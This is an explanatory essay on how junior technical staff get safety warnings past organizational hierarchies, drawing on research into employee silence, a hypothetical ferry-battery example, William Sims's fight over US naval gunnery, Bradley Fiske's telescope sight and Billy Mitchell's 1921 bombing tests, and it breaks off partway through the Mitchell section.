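# How junior technical staff get safety-critical evidence past organizational hierarchies

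## Why warnings get lost on the way up an organization

In a large organization, the people who operate, test or repair a system usually see its faults first. The people with the authority to stop it sit several levels above them and work mostly from summaries. Whether a fault is fixed in time depends a good deal on what happens to the report as it passes between them. Psychologists have studied this problem since at least 1950, when Leon Festinger argued that hierarchy restrains free communication in a group, especially criticism of high-status members by low-status ones (cited in Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*). Investigators of military failures and spacecraft accidents have found it many times. Since 2023 it has also arisen at frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also called AI labs),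 where some employees have warned about the safety of their employers' work.

### A ferry, a pump and four managers

Marta tests battery systems at a hypothetical company that builds electric ferries. She starts one system forty times in a cold chamber, and three times the cooling pump doesn't come on. A battery without cooling can overheat and burn. The company is due to deliver its first ferry in six weeks, and only the chief executive can delay it. Four managers rank between Marta and the chief executive: her supervisor, the head of testing, the director of engineering and the chief operating officer.

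Those four and the chief executive above them form Marta's chain of command, the ordered line of superiors through whom reports should go up and orders come down. A channel is any route, formal or informal, by which evidence reaches someone able to act on it. The chain of command is one channel, and a safety hotline and a chance conversation with a board member are others. If Marta uses either of those, or writes directly to the chief executive or the maritime inspectorate, she makes a bypass, which means taking evidence to someone outside or above her normal line of superiors. Because her evidence concerns a fire hazard, this is also whistleblowing, which means disclosing danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. Going over her supervisor's head about a cheaper pump supplier would be a bypass but not whistleblowing.

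The responsible office is the unit that designed or approved the system being criticized, or that others will judge by that system. Here, it is the battery group, which designed the cooling system.

Marta is junior only in that she has little authority. She may be fifty-five and know more about marine pumps than anyone above her.

Three failures in forty starts are evidence, which here means measurements, tests and incidents that another person can check. If Marta said instead that the company was rushing and somebody would get hurt, she would be giving an opinion about risk. She might well be right, but her supervisor could only decide how far to trust her, whereas anyone with a cold chamber can repeat the forty starts. Evidence rarely settles the matter by itself, though. With so few starts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and that rate is not the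 chance of a fire at sea. Estimating the fire risk from the pump's failures takes judgment, and the people above Marta can disagree with hers in good faith.

### Warnings nobody sends

A junior engineer who notices a problem may complain to a colleague but never report it to a manager. Morrison and Milliken named employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems "organizational silence" in their 2000 paper of that title, which presents a theoretical model and no data of its own. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, attributes the silence to managers' fear of negative feedback, particularly from subordinates, and to many managers' unstated beliefs that employees are out for themselves, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Morrison and Milliken expected more silence in organizations with many levels, where the people at the top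 seldom meet the people at the bottom and so trust them less. They also noted that top managers can mistake silence for consensus.

Employees can misjudge the risk of speaking up too. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, and as the story spreads, many come to believe that the company punishes dissent, whether or not it does.

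For the 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about something they thought important. When asked why, 13 of the 40 mentioned their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank, 12 feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on, 10 thought speaking up would make no difference, and 9 feared retaliation. Twenty-six of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt just as uneasy about raising it, so a fault can be widely known among staff without the chief executive hearing of it.

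The participants were a small group of volunteers from fields such as consulting, finance and advertising, and the subject they most often avoided was an incompetent colleague or boss. The 85% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for fire hazards. Their reasons for staying silent apply better there, and strikingly, outright punishment ranked below embarrassment and futility.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at beliefs that people hardly notice they hold. Their first study used interviews at a large corporation; Edmondson, in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, puts the number at more than 230, across all levels and regions. The interviewees held back good ideas as well as bad news, which is odd if fear of punishment is the whole story. A second study surveyed other people to see whether the same beliefs turned up elsewhere, and the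 last two built questionnaires for five of them and checked that the answers helped to predict silence beyond what other known factors predicted. The five unspoken rules run roughly as follows:

- Whoever created a process will take offence if you suggest changing it.
- Don't speak until you have solid data or a solution.
- Don't raise problems in front of your boss's boss.
- Take it to your boss in private before you say it in public.
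- Pointing out problems will hurt your career.

Some of this is good manners in ordinary office life, but it works against Marta. She has forty starts and no explanation, so meeting the demand for solid data would mean waiting, and she has only six weeks. The rules about the boss discourage her from bypassing him or her. The rule about offence makes her least willing to talk to the battery group.

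Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organizations for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Roughly a fifth of the variation in such beliefs was associated with the organization people worked for, so the rules are partly local custom and not only learned from parents and teachers. Organizations where the beliefs were stronger also had more silence out of fear, with a correlation of 0.68 (zero would mean no relation, one a perfect match). Teams that rated their immediate manager as open reported much less resigned silence, with a correlation of −0.78.

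The beliefs and the silence are strongly related, but the same employees reported both, and people who feel gloomy about work may answer both sets of questions more negatively. The unspoken rules are probably real and widespread, but it is much less certain how many warnings they stop.

A contract can also hold back a warning. If Marta leaves and her severance pay depends on a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticize the company), she has a financial reason to stay quiet about the pump.

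### Softening at each level

Suppose Marta does report that the cooling pump failed to start on three of forty cold starts and that the battery could overheat. Her supervisor, who has one page to cover ten tests, writes that the pump starts intermittently in the cold. The head of testing shortens this to "minor cold-weather issues, under investigation". Nobody has lied, but the chief operating officer sees only a green square for the cooling system on a chart.

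The economist Anthony Downs (1964) proposed in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, that officials inevitably distort what they pass upward and that the distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of canceling out. Senior officials then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs offered this as a hypothesis and didn't measure it. Later researchers have studied narrower cases, mostly software projects. *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Thompson and Smith, 2009) examined how project managers choose what to tell their executives. The summary of *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, warns that many employees put a positive spin on whatever they report to senior management. Milliken and colleagues, reviewing older experiments and surveys,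 add that people seem to filter information most when they badly want promotion and don't trust their boss, though the reviewers call the evidence inconsistent.

One can put a rough number on the loss by making the problem cruder. Say that a manager either passes a warning on intact or drops it, and that each of the four passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the chief executive is then

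0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

If warnings must go through four managers in turn, and each manager passes on four out of five, more than half never reach the top. For 95 in 100 to get through, each manager would have to pass on almost 99 in 100. The four-in-five rate is made up, but it shows how losses multiply along the chain. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, the economist Gordon Tullock had the same idea about garbled messages and expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain.

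The calculation assumes that each manager decides independently, but managers share a delivery date, talk to each other and read each other's wording. If the head of testing has already toned the report down, the director of engineering has less reason to forward it. If the four managers' probabilities of forwarding the report are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in turn, its chance of reaching the top falls to about 0.17.

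Shared views can also raise the chance that a warning arrives. If the four managers think exactly alike about battery complaints, either all of them forward such a complaint or none do, and the chance is 0.8. A second technician with the same complaint then adds nothing. If the managers decide independently, a second warning raises the chance that at least one arrives from 0.41 to 0.65. The calculation also counts every dropped warning as a loss, and so leaves out the probability that the warning is true.

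Organizations keep these layers because the chief executive can't read every test log. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* says that a bigger hierarchy of experts collects more information but transmits it less reliably. Downs argued that top officials need duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels to check how distorted the official reports have become, even though these extra routes look wasteful. On the figures above, bypassing three of the four managers raises a warning's chance of reaching the top from 0.41 to 0.8.

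### Judged by the office it criticizes

A warning can also reach senior management intact and then be sent back down to the group it concerns. The director of engineering reads Marta's report, sees that it concerns the battery, and naturally asks the battery group for its view. The group replies that the chamber was colder than any harbour the ferry will use and that the technician may have cycled the pump too fast.

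The battery group knows the most about the pump, so a director should consult it. But its members also designed the pump, promised the delivery date and will take the blame for a delay. Morrison and Milliken note that people who receive negative feedback often dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever gave it, and that feedback from below seems less accurate and less legitimate to them than feedback from above. The responsible office may therefore reject a sound warning because it sincerely believes the warning is wrong. Lieutenant William Sims faced this problem when the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance judged his criticisms of its own gunnery equipment.

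An independent test, which people outside the responsible office design or run, could resolve the dispute, but Marta needs someone else to order it. Another laboratory would repeat the forty starts at harbour temperatures with its own technician, so nobody would have to decide whether Marta is trustworthy or the battery group is defensive. If the pump starts every time over a long enough run, her warning was probably a false alarm, meaning the danger doesn't exist or is much smaller than she claimed.

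### Heard and outweighed

Finally, the chief executive may hear and understand the whole warning and still deliver the ferry, because the buyer will charge a penalty for lateness, the pump has a manual override, and three in forty seems low.

Senior people frequently ignore the bad news that employees do bring them, which the MIT Sloan article lists among its "inconvenient truths". The article draws on 14 studies over 15 years, all of them about software and information technology projects, according to Working Capital Review. Mark Keil, one of the researchers, blames overconfidence and escalating commitment to a project, which he calls occupational hazards of the executive suite. But an executive who overrides a warning has not necessarily made a mistake. Delay has drawbacks, some of them for safety (the old diesel ferry may be worse), and a company that stopped for every anomaly would never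 deliver anything. The decision should be judged by whether the executive weighed the actual evidence or just the green square.

Who hears a warning also matters. Detert, Burris and colleagues studied managers and professionals in several industries and found that how much speaking up achieved varied with the listener's rank and with whether the listener was inside or outside the unit. A sympathetic colleague in another department can fully agree with a warning without changing anything. Marta needs a sponsor, a senior person who uses their own authority to get a junior person's evidence acted on. If the chief operating officer tells the chief executive that he won't sign for delivery until another laboratory has run the pump, he puts his authority behind her evidence of three failures.

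Military cases are useful for studying how warnings get lost because the chain of command is explicit, the rules are strict, and, as Drake and McClain (2024) argue in *Deviance and Innovation*, members of the services tend to see innovation as deviance. But the well-known cases are not a random sample, because historians mostly remember the junior officers who turned out to be right. This selection bias limits what anyone can conclude from counting them.

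## US naval gunnery, 1898 to 1909

American warships in the 1890s seldom hit their targets. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, they fired 9,500 shots, all from fairly close range, and 121 hit, a little over one in a hundred. The historian Elting Morison (1950) reports that in peacetime target practice in 1899, five ships of the North Atlantic Squadron each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away. Between them, they put two shots through its sails.

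The United States had still won the war, so few senior officers thought gunnery needed fixing, but Lieutenant William Sims did. A British captain had taught him a method that worked far better, and he had measurements to prove it. His reports reached the right offices in Washington, but those offices did not act on them, largely because the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the Navy's guns and sights, also judged complaints about that equipment.

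### Aiming from a rolling deck

Before 1898 a gun pointer (the sailor who aimed the gun) estimated the range, typically about 2,800 yards, then turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the matching angle and left it there. He looked along open sights, much like those on a rifle, and waited for the ship's roll to bring them onto the target, so he could fire only as often as the ship rolled. He also had to decide to fire just before the sights reached the target, to allow for the delay between deciding and pressing the button. The delay differed from man to man, and each pointer learned his own through long practice. Some ships already carried telescope sights, but crews had lashed them to the barrel, and pointers avoided them because the recoil drove the eyepiece into the pointer's eye.

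In 1898 Captain Percy Scott of the Royal Navy was watching his crews on HMS *Scylla* shoot badly in rough weather when he noticed that one pointer was doing better than the rest. Without realizing it, the man was working his elevating wheel back and forth to hold the gun near the target as the ship rolled. Scott decided to teach everyone to do this deliberately.

Scott changed the gear ratio so that a turn of the wheel moved the barrel fast enough to keep up with the ship's roll. He remounted the telescopes so that the eyepiece stayed still when the barrel recoiled. For daily practice, he had a small target cranked up and down in front of the muzzle while the pointer followed it and shot at it with a small rifle fixed inside the big gun. These changes produced continuous-aim firing, in which the pointer keeps his sight on the target through the whole roll and can fire as soon as the gun is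 loaded. By his own count, the *Scylla*'s 4.7-inch guns hit with 56 of 70 rounds at the prize firing of May 1899. He had brought three officers from other ships as umpires, though nobody required him to.

Morison puts the later improvement in British and American accuracy at about 3,000% in six years, though he concedes that the number means little by itself. He also compares the five ships' shooting at the lightship with that of a single naval gunner six years later, who made 15 hits in one minute from the same 1,600 yards on a target 75 feet by 25, half of them in a bull's-eye 50 inches square. This sets one man, presumably a very good one, against a whole squadron, so it can't be read as an average, but luck or a favorable choice of gunner seem unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

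### Thirteen reports

Sims joined the battleship *Kentucky* at Gibraltar in November 1900, according to his biography at the Naval History and Heritage Command, and sailed to China. He was 42 and had spent the previous three years as a naval attaché in Europe, studying other countries' fleets. On the China Station he met Scott, who by then commanded HMS *Terrible* and explained the whole system to him.

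Sims tried the method before he recommended it. With Scott's help, he modified the gear on his own ship and trained the gun crews for a few months. At the next target practice, the ship easily outshot every other ship in the Asiatic Fleet. Other officers on the station joined in. Commander H. F. Leary later wrote in *Gunnery and Turret Design* that they altered gun sights and bought telescopes.

Sims then sent Washington thirteen official reports over two years. In them he set out the records of Scott's ships and his own test results, described the mechanisms and the training, and explained why most American equipment would need changing. The elevating gear was often too stiff or slow to follow a target through a roll. The few telescopes on board had cross wires so thick that they hid the target.

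The Bureau of Ordnance and the Bureau of Navigation, which managed personnel and training, didn't answer Sims's reports. Officials didn't believe the claims and filed the reports away. Morison says Sims was delighted to learn later that cockroaches had half eaten some of them.

Sims began to write in shocking language so that, as he told a friend, the reports would be "dangerous documents to leave neglected in the files." He also began sending copies to other officers in the fleet, who could check his claims against their own experience. Once the claims were circulating, the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance replied.

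The chief wrote that American equipment was in general as good as British equipment. This was roughly true of standard-issue equipment, but Sims was reporting results that Scott had achieved with equipment he had rebuilt. The chief reasoned that the men must therefore be at fault, and that training them was the job of the ships' officers. This made the problem the fleet's responsibility instead of his bureau's, but the officers couldn't solve it without better gear. Finally, he said that continuous-aim firing was impossible and that his bureau had tested it.

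When Sims persisted, the replies became personal. Officers who forwarded his reports added notes telling him that others were just as loyal and much less difficult. Some called him a crack-brained egotist, and he was also accused of falsifying his evidence. That last accusation was the serious one because his whole case consisted of hit counts, and counting the hits again would have settled it.

### The test in the Navy Yard

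For its test, the bureau put five men on the elevating gear of a six-inch gun and found that they couldn't move the barrel fast enough to compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. A single pointer therefore couldn't do it either. The bureau seems to have reported its measurements honestly.

But it had run the test at the Washington Navy Yard, on solid ground. A gun barrel weighs several tons and sits on pivots, more or less balanced. When a ship rolls under it, inertia tends to keep the barrel pointing where it was, so the pointer mainly has to turn his wheel enough to overcome friction and correct small errors. In the yard the ground didn't move, so to produce the same movement between gun and mount, the five men had to heave the barrel up, stop it, and heave it down again, which was much harder than the job Sims had described.

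A simpler objection, requiring no physics, was that crews on Scott's ships and on some American ones were already using the method when the chief wrote that it couldn't be done. One working example refutes a claim of impossibility, so the sensible response was to look for the mistake in the calculation. The bureau could have sent an officer to China to count hits, or asked the admiral there to do it.

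The trial might have been useful if the bureau had drawn a narrower conclusion. Sims had said that much of the existing gear was inadequate, so a failure in the yard was a reason to examine the gear and perhaps to try Scott's ratio. Instead, the bureau designed, ran and interpreted a test of equipment it had supplied, then announced that the equipment was fine. It defended its torpedoes in a similar way in the 1940s.

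Morison's deeper explanation for the resistance is that a navy is a society built around its weapons, and its members sense that a new weapon will rearrange their lives. He points out that they were right. Gunnery officers, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became some of the most important people on a ship after 1903, and the promotion lists soon showed it. The idea is attractive but nearly impossible to check, since the officials, as Morison allows, may not have recognized this motive in themselves. Pride in their equipment, a recent victory and an insulting correspondent 8,000 miles away would probably have been enough to make them resist.

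Money was also an obstacle, because a lieutenant was asking for new sights and gears on every ship. Leary, who is reluctant to blame the officers of the 1890s, says that Congress had given the Navy little money or attention before the war with Spain.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Theodore Roosevelt became president in September 1901, after McKinley's assassination. Sims talked the matter over with Albert Key, a friend and fellow officer, then went over his superiors' heads and wrote to Roosevelt, about the highest authority to whom an American officer can appeal. The Naval War College Archives' *William S. Sims papers* date the letter to November 1901 and say that he had already appealed to the bureau chiefs and the secretary of the navy without result. Morison says that Sims told Roosevelt about Scott's records, the poor state of American gunnery and the Navy Department's refusal to act.

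The surviving correspondence is less enthusiastic than the popular version, in which Roosevelt reads Sims's letter, sees at once that he is right and sends for him. Roosevelt passed the letter and an accompanying memorandum to William Cowles, a naval officer and Roosevelt's brother-in-law, who returned them on 17 December. In the *Letter from William S. Cowles to Theodore Roosevelt* (1901), Cowles called Sims an alarmist but wanted him encouraged to improve gunnery and target practice.

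Roosevelt replied on 27 December, in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to William Sowden Sims* (1901), that Sims was too pessimistic about the quality of American ships. But he thanked Sims for his useful suggestions and said he would rather have him think the Navy not good enough than too good. Roosevelt had asked someone who knew the service and heard that the lieutenant exaggerated. He did not take Sims's word for it, but he kept listening and did not punish him.

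Nearly a year passed before Sims got any authority. According to the Naval War College Archives, Roosevelt recalled him from China in 1902 after the Atlantic Fleet had scored poorly in target practice. If that is the right order of events, the letter earned Sims a hearing, and the fleet's poor scores were a large part of why he then got authority. The scores came from ships Sims had nothing to do with, so nobody could attribute them to his temper.

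Roosevelt made Sims Inspector of Target Practice late that year. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Sims, William Sowden*, Roosevelt gave him a chance to prove the system's value instead of berating him for insubordination. Sims now had a sponsor and could try the system on the whole fleet. He held the post for more than six years.

### Scores and trophies

Sims's friend Albert Niblack was the first inspector, and Sims later held the job. *Laying the Groundwork for Sims* (Blackley, 2023) argues that Niblack was a driving force in the Navy's modernization whom Sims has since overshadowed. Sims knew that Niblack was about to leave and thought the post would give him the leverage he lacked.

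He used it to make ships compete. In March and April 1903 the Atlantic fleet held the new style of target practice off Pensacola, Florida. Leary calls the results very good considering the equipment, and says they also exposed faults in it, from the marking of the sights to the handling of ammunition. Once every ship had a score, a captain with bad sights had his own reason to complain about them. Demands for better equipment, which had previously come from one lieutenant, began to come from the whole fleet.

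Many officers disliked the system, and some still thought competition unnecessary when Leary was writing. Scientific American's *Target Practice* credits competition with most of the Navy's improvement. Winning crews received trophies and letters of commendation, and their members could wear a gunnery "E" on their uniforms. Ridley McLean, who had served with Sims in China, became his assistant and wrote the procedures for the Navy's gunnery manual, as USNI Blog recounts. Instructions issued in 1905 explained the training in detail, so a ship could adopt the method even if no one aboard had met Sims or Scott.

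The bureau was persuaded, or at least cooperated. In September 1903 Rear Admiral Henry Taylor, chief of the Bureau of Navigation, reported in *Letter from Henry Clay Taylor to Theodore Roosevelt* (1903) that the Navy's marksmanship was improving, though still inferior to Germany's, and that the Bureau of Ordnance was preparing new sights. He enclosed a memorandum by Sims, who less than two years earlier had needed to go around the bureaus to reach the president.

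Sims kept sending Roosevelt results for years. His *Letter from William Sowden Sims to Theodore Roosevelt* (1908) accompanied a comparison of firing in 1907 and 1908, which showed improvement across the board under more severe conditions. By then Sims was evaluating his own program, although the ships' crews did the firing.

Leary says outright that target scores are not the same as readiness for battle, which qualifies the success story a little. Sims's system began at 1,600 yards. By 1915 the Navy's rules called for opening fire at 18,000 yards, and later inspections found many ships that were not entirely ready for a fight.

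The other is a series of turret explosions, on the *Massachusetts* in 1903, the *Missouri* in 1904, the *Kearsarge* in 1905 and the *Georgia* in 1907. Everyone in the fleet was trying to shoot fast. Leary says that crews made mistakes but were not wholly to blame, because the turrets themselves were unsafe. He calls the officers who wanted to stop the practices misguided. But they had a point, because a competition that rewards speed will expose the weaknesses in a design, and this one did so with men in the turrets.

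Sims had complained about turrets before the explosions. On the *Kentucky* he told his shipmates that anyone standing on deck could look through the gap around the guns and spit straight into the powder magazine. The other officers were furious with him, then admitted he was right. After the *Missouri* explosion, the Navy fitted shutters to stop flame passing between the turret and the handling room below, and in new ships it split the ammunition hoist into two stages. Most of the hazards that Leary describes were regulated only after an accident.

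### Whether the Navy could have reformed itself

Morison concludes that the Navy broke down when it had to adapt, and that only a superior outside force could end the deadlock. He cites the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan's view that no military service should or can reform itself, and wonders whether the same holds for any society.

Morison was not a neutral observer, because he had married one of Sims's daughters (Naval War College Archives, biographical note). He made some of the sharpest criticisms of Sims, but he also put his father-in-law at the center of the story. In *A WWI Naval Officer's Story*, Tom Hone (2013), a former Naval War College teacher, faults Morison's biography of Sims for neglecting the people around Sims.

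In Hone's account, Sims had many allies. Rear Admiral George Remey, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, made sure in 1901 that Sims's papers reached the Navy Department. Key advised him on the letter. Taylor, who worked in one of the two bureaus that had ignored the reports, made sure Sims became inspector. President Theodore Roosevelt also already knew Sims's work. As assistant secretary of the navy, he had read and admired the detailed intelligence reports that Sims sent from Paris as attaché in 1897 and 1898.

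Morison's description of Sims as an "obscure junior officer" therefore needs some correction. When Sims wrote his letter, he was already on the staff of the Asiatic Fleet's commander in chief. He had a patron among naval officers, and the president already knew that his reports were good. A lieutenant without these advantages could have taken all the same steps and been reprimanded.

The Navy had already ordered regular gunnery instruction fourteen months before Sims wrote to Roosevelt, and before he joined the *Kentucky*. In March 1900 the captain of the *Amphitrite*, a gunnery training ship, sent the Bureau of Navigation his proposals for a uniform system of gunnery instruction, and the bureau adopted them in six months. *General Order No. 9* (Crowninshield, 1900), issued on 18 September, required the instruction every year. Leary calls this the first real start on systematic gunnery training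 in the Navy.

The service could reform its gunnery training fairly quickly through the ordinary chain of command. The *Amphitrite*'s captain had advantages that Sims lacked. He commanded a ship, his subject was training, and the bureau he wrote to hadn't designed the guns. Agreeing with him embarrassed nobody in particular. Sims, however, was telling the Bureau of Ordnance that its sights were useless and its calculations wrong.

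A narrower version of Morison's conclusion is better supported. An outside force was probably necessary to overrule the responsible office on a question about its own equipment, at least within a couple of years. The evidence doesn't show that the Navy was incapable of change in general. With Niblack in the inspector's office and Scott's scores known throughout the China Station, the method might well have arrived later without Roosevelt. Two political scientists, Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen, later built rival theories about whether civilians or officers drive such reforms. Both groups played a part in this case, so it can be used to support either theory.

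### Fiske's telescope

Continuous-aim firing depended on a telescopic sight that a pointer could safely keep his eye to. Lieutenant Bradley Fiske of the US Navy had invented such a sight years before Sims met Scott. Morison contrasts Fiske with Sims. He writes that Fiske's captain, Robley Evans, condemned the sight in 1892, and that Fiske, who enjoyed designing things more than fighting for them, turned to a range finder instead.

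Fiske remembered it differently and kept the letters, which he printed in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1909) and again in his autobiography, *From Midshipman to Rear-Admiral*. When he first took the sight to Commander William Folger, chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, Folger objected, then within half an hour declared it a great invention. Folger sent it to the gunboat *Yorktown* for a trial, but it sat in its box for a year until Fiske happened to join the ship.

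Early in 1892 a gun captain fired four shots using the sight. All four fell close together, about 400 yards short. Fiske took this to mean that the sight worked but that he had adjusted it wrongly in his hurry. The recoil had also cut Evans's executive officer over the eye. Evans reported that the sight was "of no value on board ship," and every officer aboard agreed with him. Fiske went down to his cabin so discouraged that he had to keep reminding himself that Folger, and one officer he had won over on another ship, supported him.

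But Fiske wrote an official letter to Folger explaining the error and asking for ten more rounds, and the bureau ordered Evans to let him have them. On a September afternoon off Unalaska, Alaska, he fired five shots with the unaltered sight. The fourth brought the target down. The fifth, fired at the wreckage, landed about ten feet from the center, and the others landed closer. Five shots fired by the inventor are a small sample, and Fiske admitted that they couldn't be compared mathematically with the 18 that the crews had fired that morning over open sights. The bureau sensibly called the results promising and asked where it could buy two more sets for further trials.

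In 1892 the Bureau of Ordnance, which later tested Sims's method on dry land, overruled a captain on the word of Lieutenant Fiske and had the experiment repeated at sea. The bureau had a different chief then, which may fully explain the different response. But Fiske was also offering the bureau an invention, while Sims was sending it a list of its failures.

Boards of officers tested Fiske's telescope sight on another ship in 1893 and 1894 and liked it very much, except for a mounting that couldn't withstand the shock of firing. Fiske designed a stronger one. The Navy then issued telescope sights for a decade without involving him and, by his account, kept using a spring connection that he had already abandoned as defective. According to USNI Blog, the Navy considered fitting a new sight to every gun an unnecessary expense and didn't do so until Sims was inspector. The telescopes that Sims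 found in China, with their thick wires and dangerous eyepieces, had developed from an idea the bureau had approved.

Fiske got his evidence through the official channel and won the argument. But he lacked the authority to insist that ships use the device properly, and he had no score to show captains what they were losing by leaving it in the box.

### What the insults did

Sims wrote to a fellow officer in 1902 that he would let honest opponents live, but that when someone in a high position used shiftiness to save face at the Navy's expense, "I want that man's blood." He told another friend that he wanted scalps or nothing. He had already told his superiors that the *Kentucky*, the fleet's newest battleship, was a crime rather than a battleship.

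Sims started sending copies of his reports around the fleet at about the same time as he began using this language. Morison attributes the bureau's reply to the copies, because officials knew that other officers were talking about the claims. Sims credited the language with breaking the silence in Washington, but a polite report with the same circulation might have done as well. The insults may have helped the copies to circulate, since people pass on a rude letter more readily than a dull one.

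Sims's manners made it easier to reject the evidence, because officials who didn't want to discuss hit rates could discuss his manners instead, and several did. Even Cowles, who was sympathetic, came away thinking him an alarmist. Morison makes the most telling complaint, that Sims prolonged the resistance he was trying to overcome by turning the dispute into a fight in which "self-respecting men could not capitulate" without looking weak or wrong. Roosevelt's intervention settled the matter, but it left bitterness in the service that Morison says nobody could hide or heal.

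Sims could be tactful when it suited him. Hone notes that he paid close attention to timing, put up with personal attacks and backed his criticisms with facts. Hone also notes that Sims once said he wasn't going to put his head in a noose unnecessarily. His career didn't suffer. He became a lieutenant commander in 1902, the year he took over target practice, and before leaving office in March 1909 Roosevelt made sure Sims got command of the battleship *Minnesota*.

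## American military aviation in the 1920s

Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell was a senior officer. He had led nearly 1,500 aircraft in one offensive in France in 1918, newspapers printed what he said, and by 1921 he was second in command of the Air Service, the Army's flying branch. But men who didn't fly ran the Army. Mitchell's superior, Major General Charles Menoher, was an artilleryman who had never been up in an airplane, according to Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008).

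Mitchell said that airplanes could sink battleships. To prove it he needed the Navy, which owned the battleships and would set the rules for any test. Sims had been in much the same position twenty years earlier, but without a general's rank or a following in Congress, so Mitchell's case shows how much those advantages can help someone who goes around his superiors. Rear Admiral William Moffett is a useful comparison because he spent the same years getting aircraft into the fleet and worked almost entirely within the Navy. Mitchell wanted one air force, independent of both services, while Moffett wanted the Navy to keep its own planes.

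### Dummy bombs on the *Indiana*

The Navy was responsible for battleships, and it ran the first test itself. In late 1920 its planes dropped dummy bombs on the old battleship *Indiana*, and crews then set off explosives where the dummies had landed. Captain William Leahy, who directed gunnery for the tests, concluded that aerial bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put it completely out of action. The Navy published his conclusion only after newspapers in London and New York had printed photographs of the damage. According to Air Force Magazine, the Navy also assumed that 11% of bombs would hit, which limited the number of charges, though other evidence suggested about 40%.

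Captain Alfred Johnson explains in his 1959 account, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, that the Navy wanted to learn how well a hull withstood charges of known size at known distances. Placing the charges by hand was a sensible way to measure this, but Leahy drew a conclusion about bombers from a test in which no plane had dropped a live bomb. The Navy's own historians call the test "somewhat rigged" in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon*. The Bureau of Ordnance had made a similar mistake with the gun in the Washington Navy Yard.

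### One battleship, two experiments

In January 1921 Mitchell told a House committee that the Air Service could sink any ship in existence, and asked for a warship to attack in front of observers. Two members each introduced a resolution urging the Navy to provide targets, and the Navy agreed to joint tests before either came to a vote. Johnson, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft, says that the Navy had already planned the tests in December. Ships were available because the peace settlement had given the United States several German warships, on condition that it destroy or disarm them by 9 August 1921. The largest was the battleship *Ostfriesland*.

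The Army and Navy officers met twice in May to settle the rules, and the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* reproduces the minutes. Captain Kurtz, for the Navy, opened by saying that the main object was to learn the effect of the explosives. The Navy would start with small bombs and work up to big ones, and a board of officers would go aboard between attacks to record the damage. When Mitchell said his fliers would want to "follow up our attacks and push it," Captain Watts replied that this was all right for destroying a ship, "but we want to determine the effect."

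Both aims were reasonable, but there was only one battleship, and sinking it as fast as possible made it impossible to find out what a 600-pound bomb does to a ship's armor.

The Navy agreed to let Mitchell use slightly heavier bombs in two of the attacks and approach from any direction, but it refused to allow torpedoes or move the target. Mitchell had asked for a site off Cape Hatteras, about 30 miles from shore, so that a plane with one dead engine could get home. The Navy anchored the *Ostfriesland* about 70 miles from the Army's airfield. According to Air Force Magazine, the Navy made the tests as difficult for Mitchell as it could. Johnson replies that the fleet usually practiced at the site it chose, that the water off Hatteras was too deep for anchoring, and that the Hatteras site would have required another airfield. The Navy's reasons seem adequate, though they also served its interests.

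The rule about the heaviest bombs, which weighed 2,000 pounds, caused the most trouble later. According to Air Force Magazine, it allowed the Army only two hits with them. Johnson says that the War Department asked for at least two hits and that the Navy agreed. In the minutes, Mitchell himself spoke of "not less than 2 hits," which supports Johnson's account. But Johnson also told Mitchell that planes could drop only one large bomb at a time.

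At the end of the second conference, Mitchell said everything was satisfactory. He added that he didn't like going into the tests without ever having dropped a bomb at a ship.

### The sinking of the *Ostfriesland*

The attack on the battleship took two days, 20 and 21 July 1921. Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, an article he published that October, gives the number of bombs dropped and the number of direct hits:

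| Attack | Bomb weight | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 20 July | 250 lb | 33 | 8 |
| Navy, 20 July | 550 lb | 8 | 4 |
| Army, 20 July | 600 lb | 11 | 1 |
| Army, morning of 21 July | about 1,000 lb | 5 | 3 |
| Army, midday on 21 July | 2,000 lb | 7 | 0 |

In total, 64 bombs made 16 direct hits, and the seven that finished the ship all missed it.

Mitchell had planned it that way. Much of the blast from a bomb that explodes on an open deck escapes into the air, but when a bomb explodes underwater beside a ship, the water carries the shock to the hull below the armor. Earlier that year, a 100-pound bomb had landed near the minesweeper *Sandpiper* and damaged its condenser without hitting the ship. Johnson had told Mitchell about this in a friendly conversation, and they had agreed that near misses would probably do more harm than hits.

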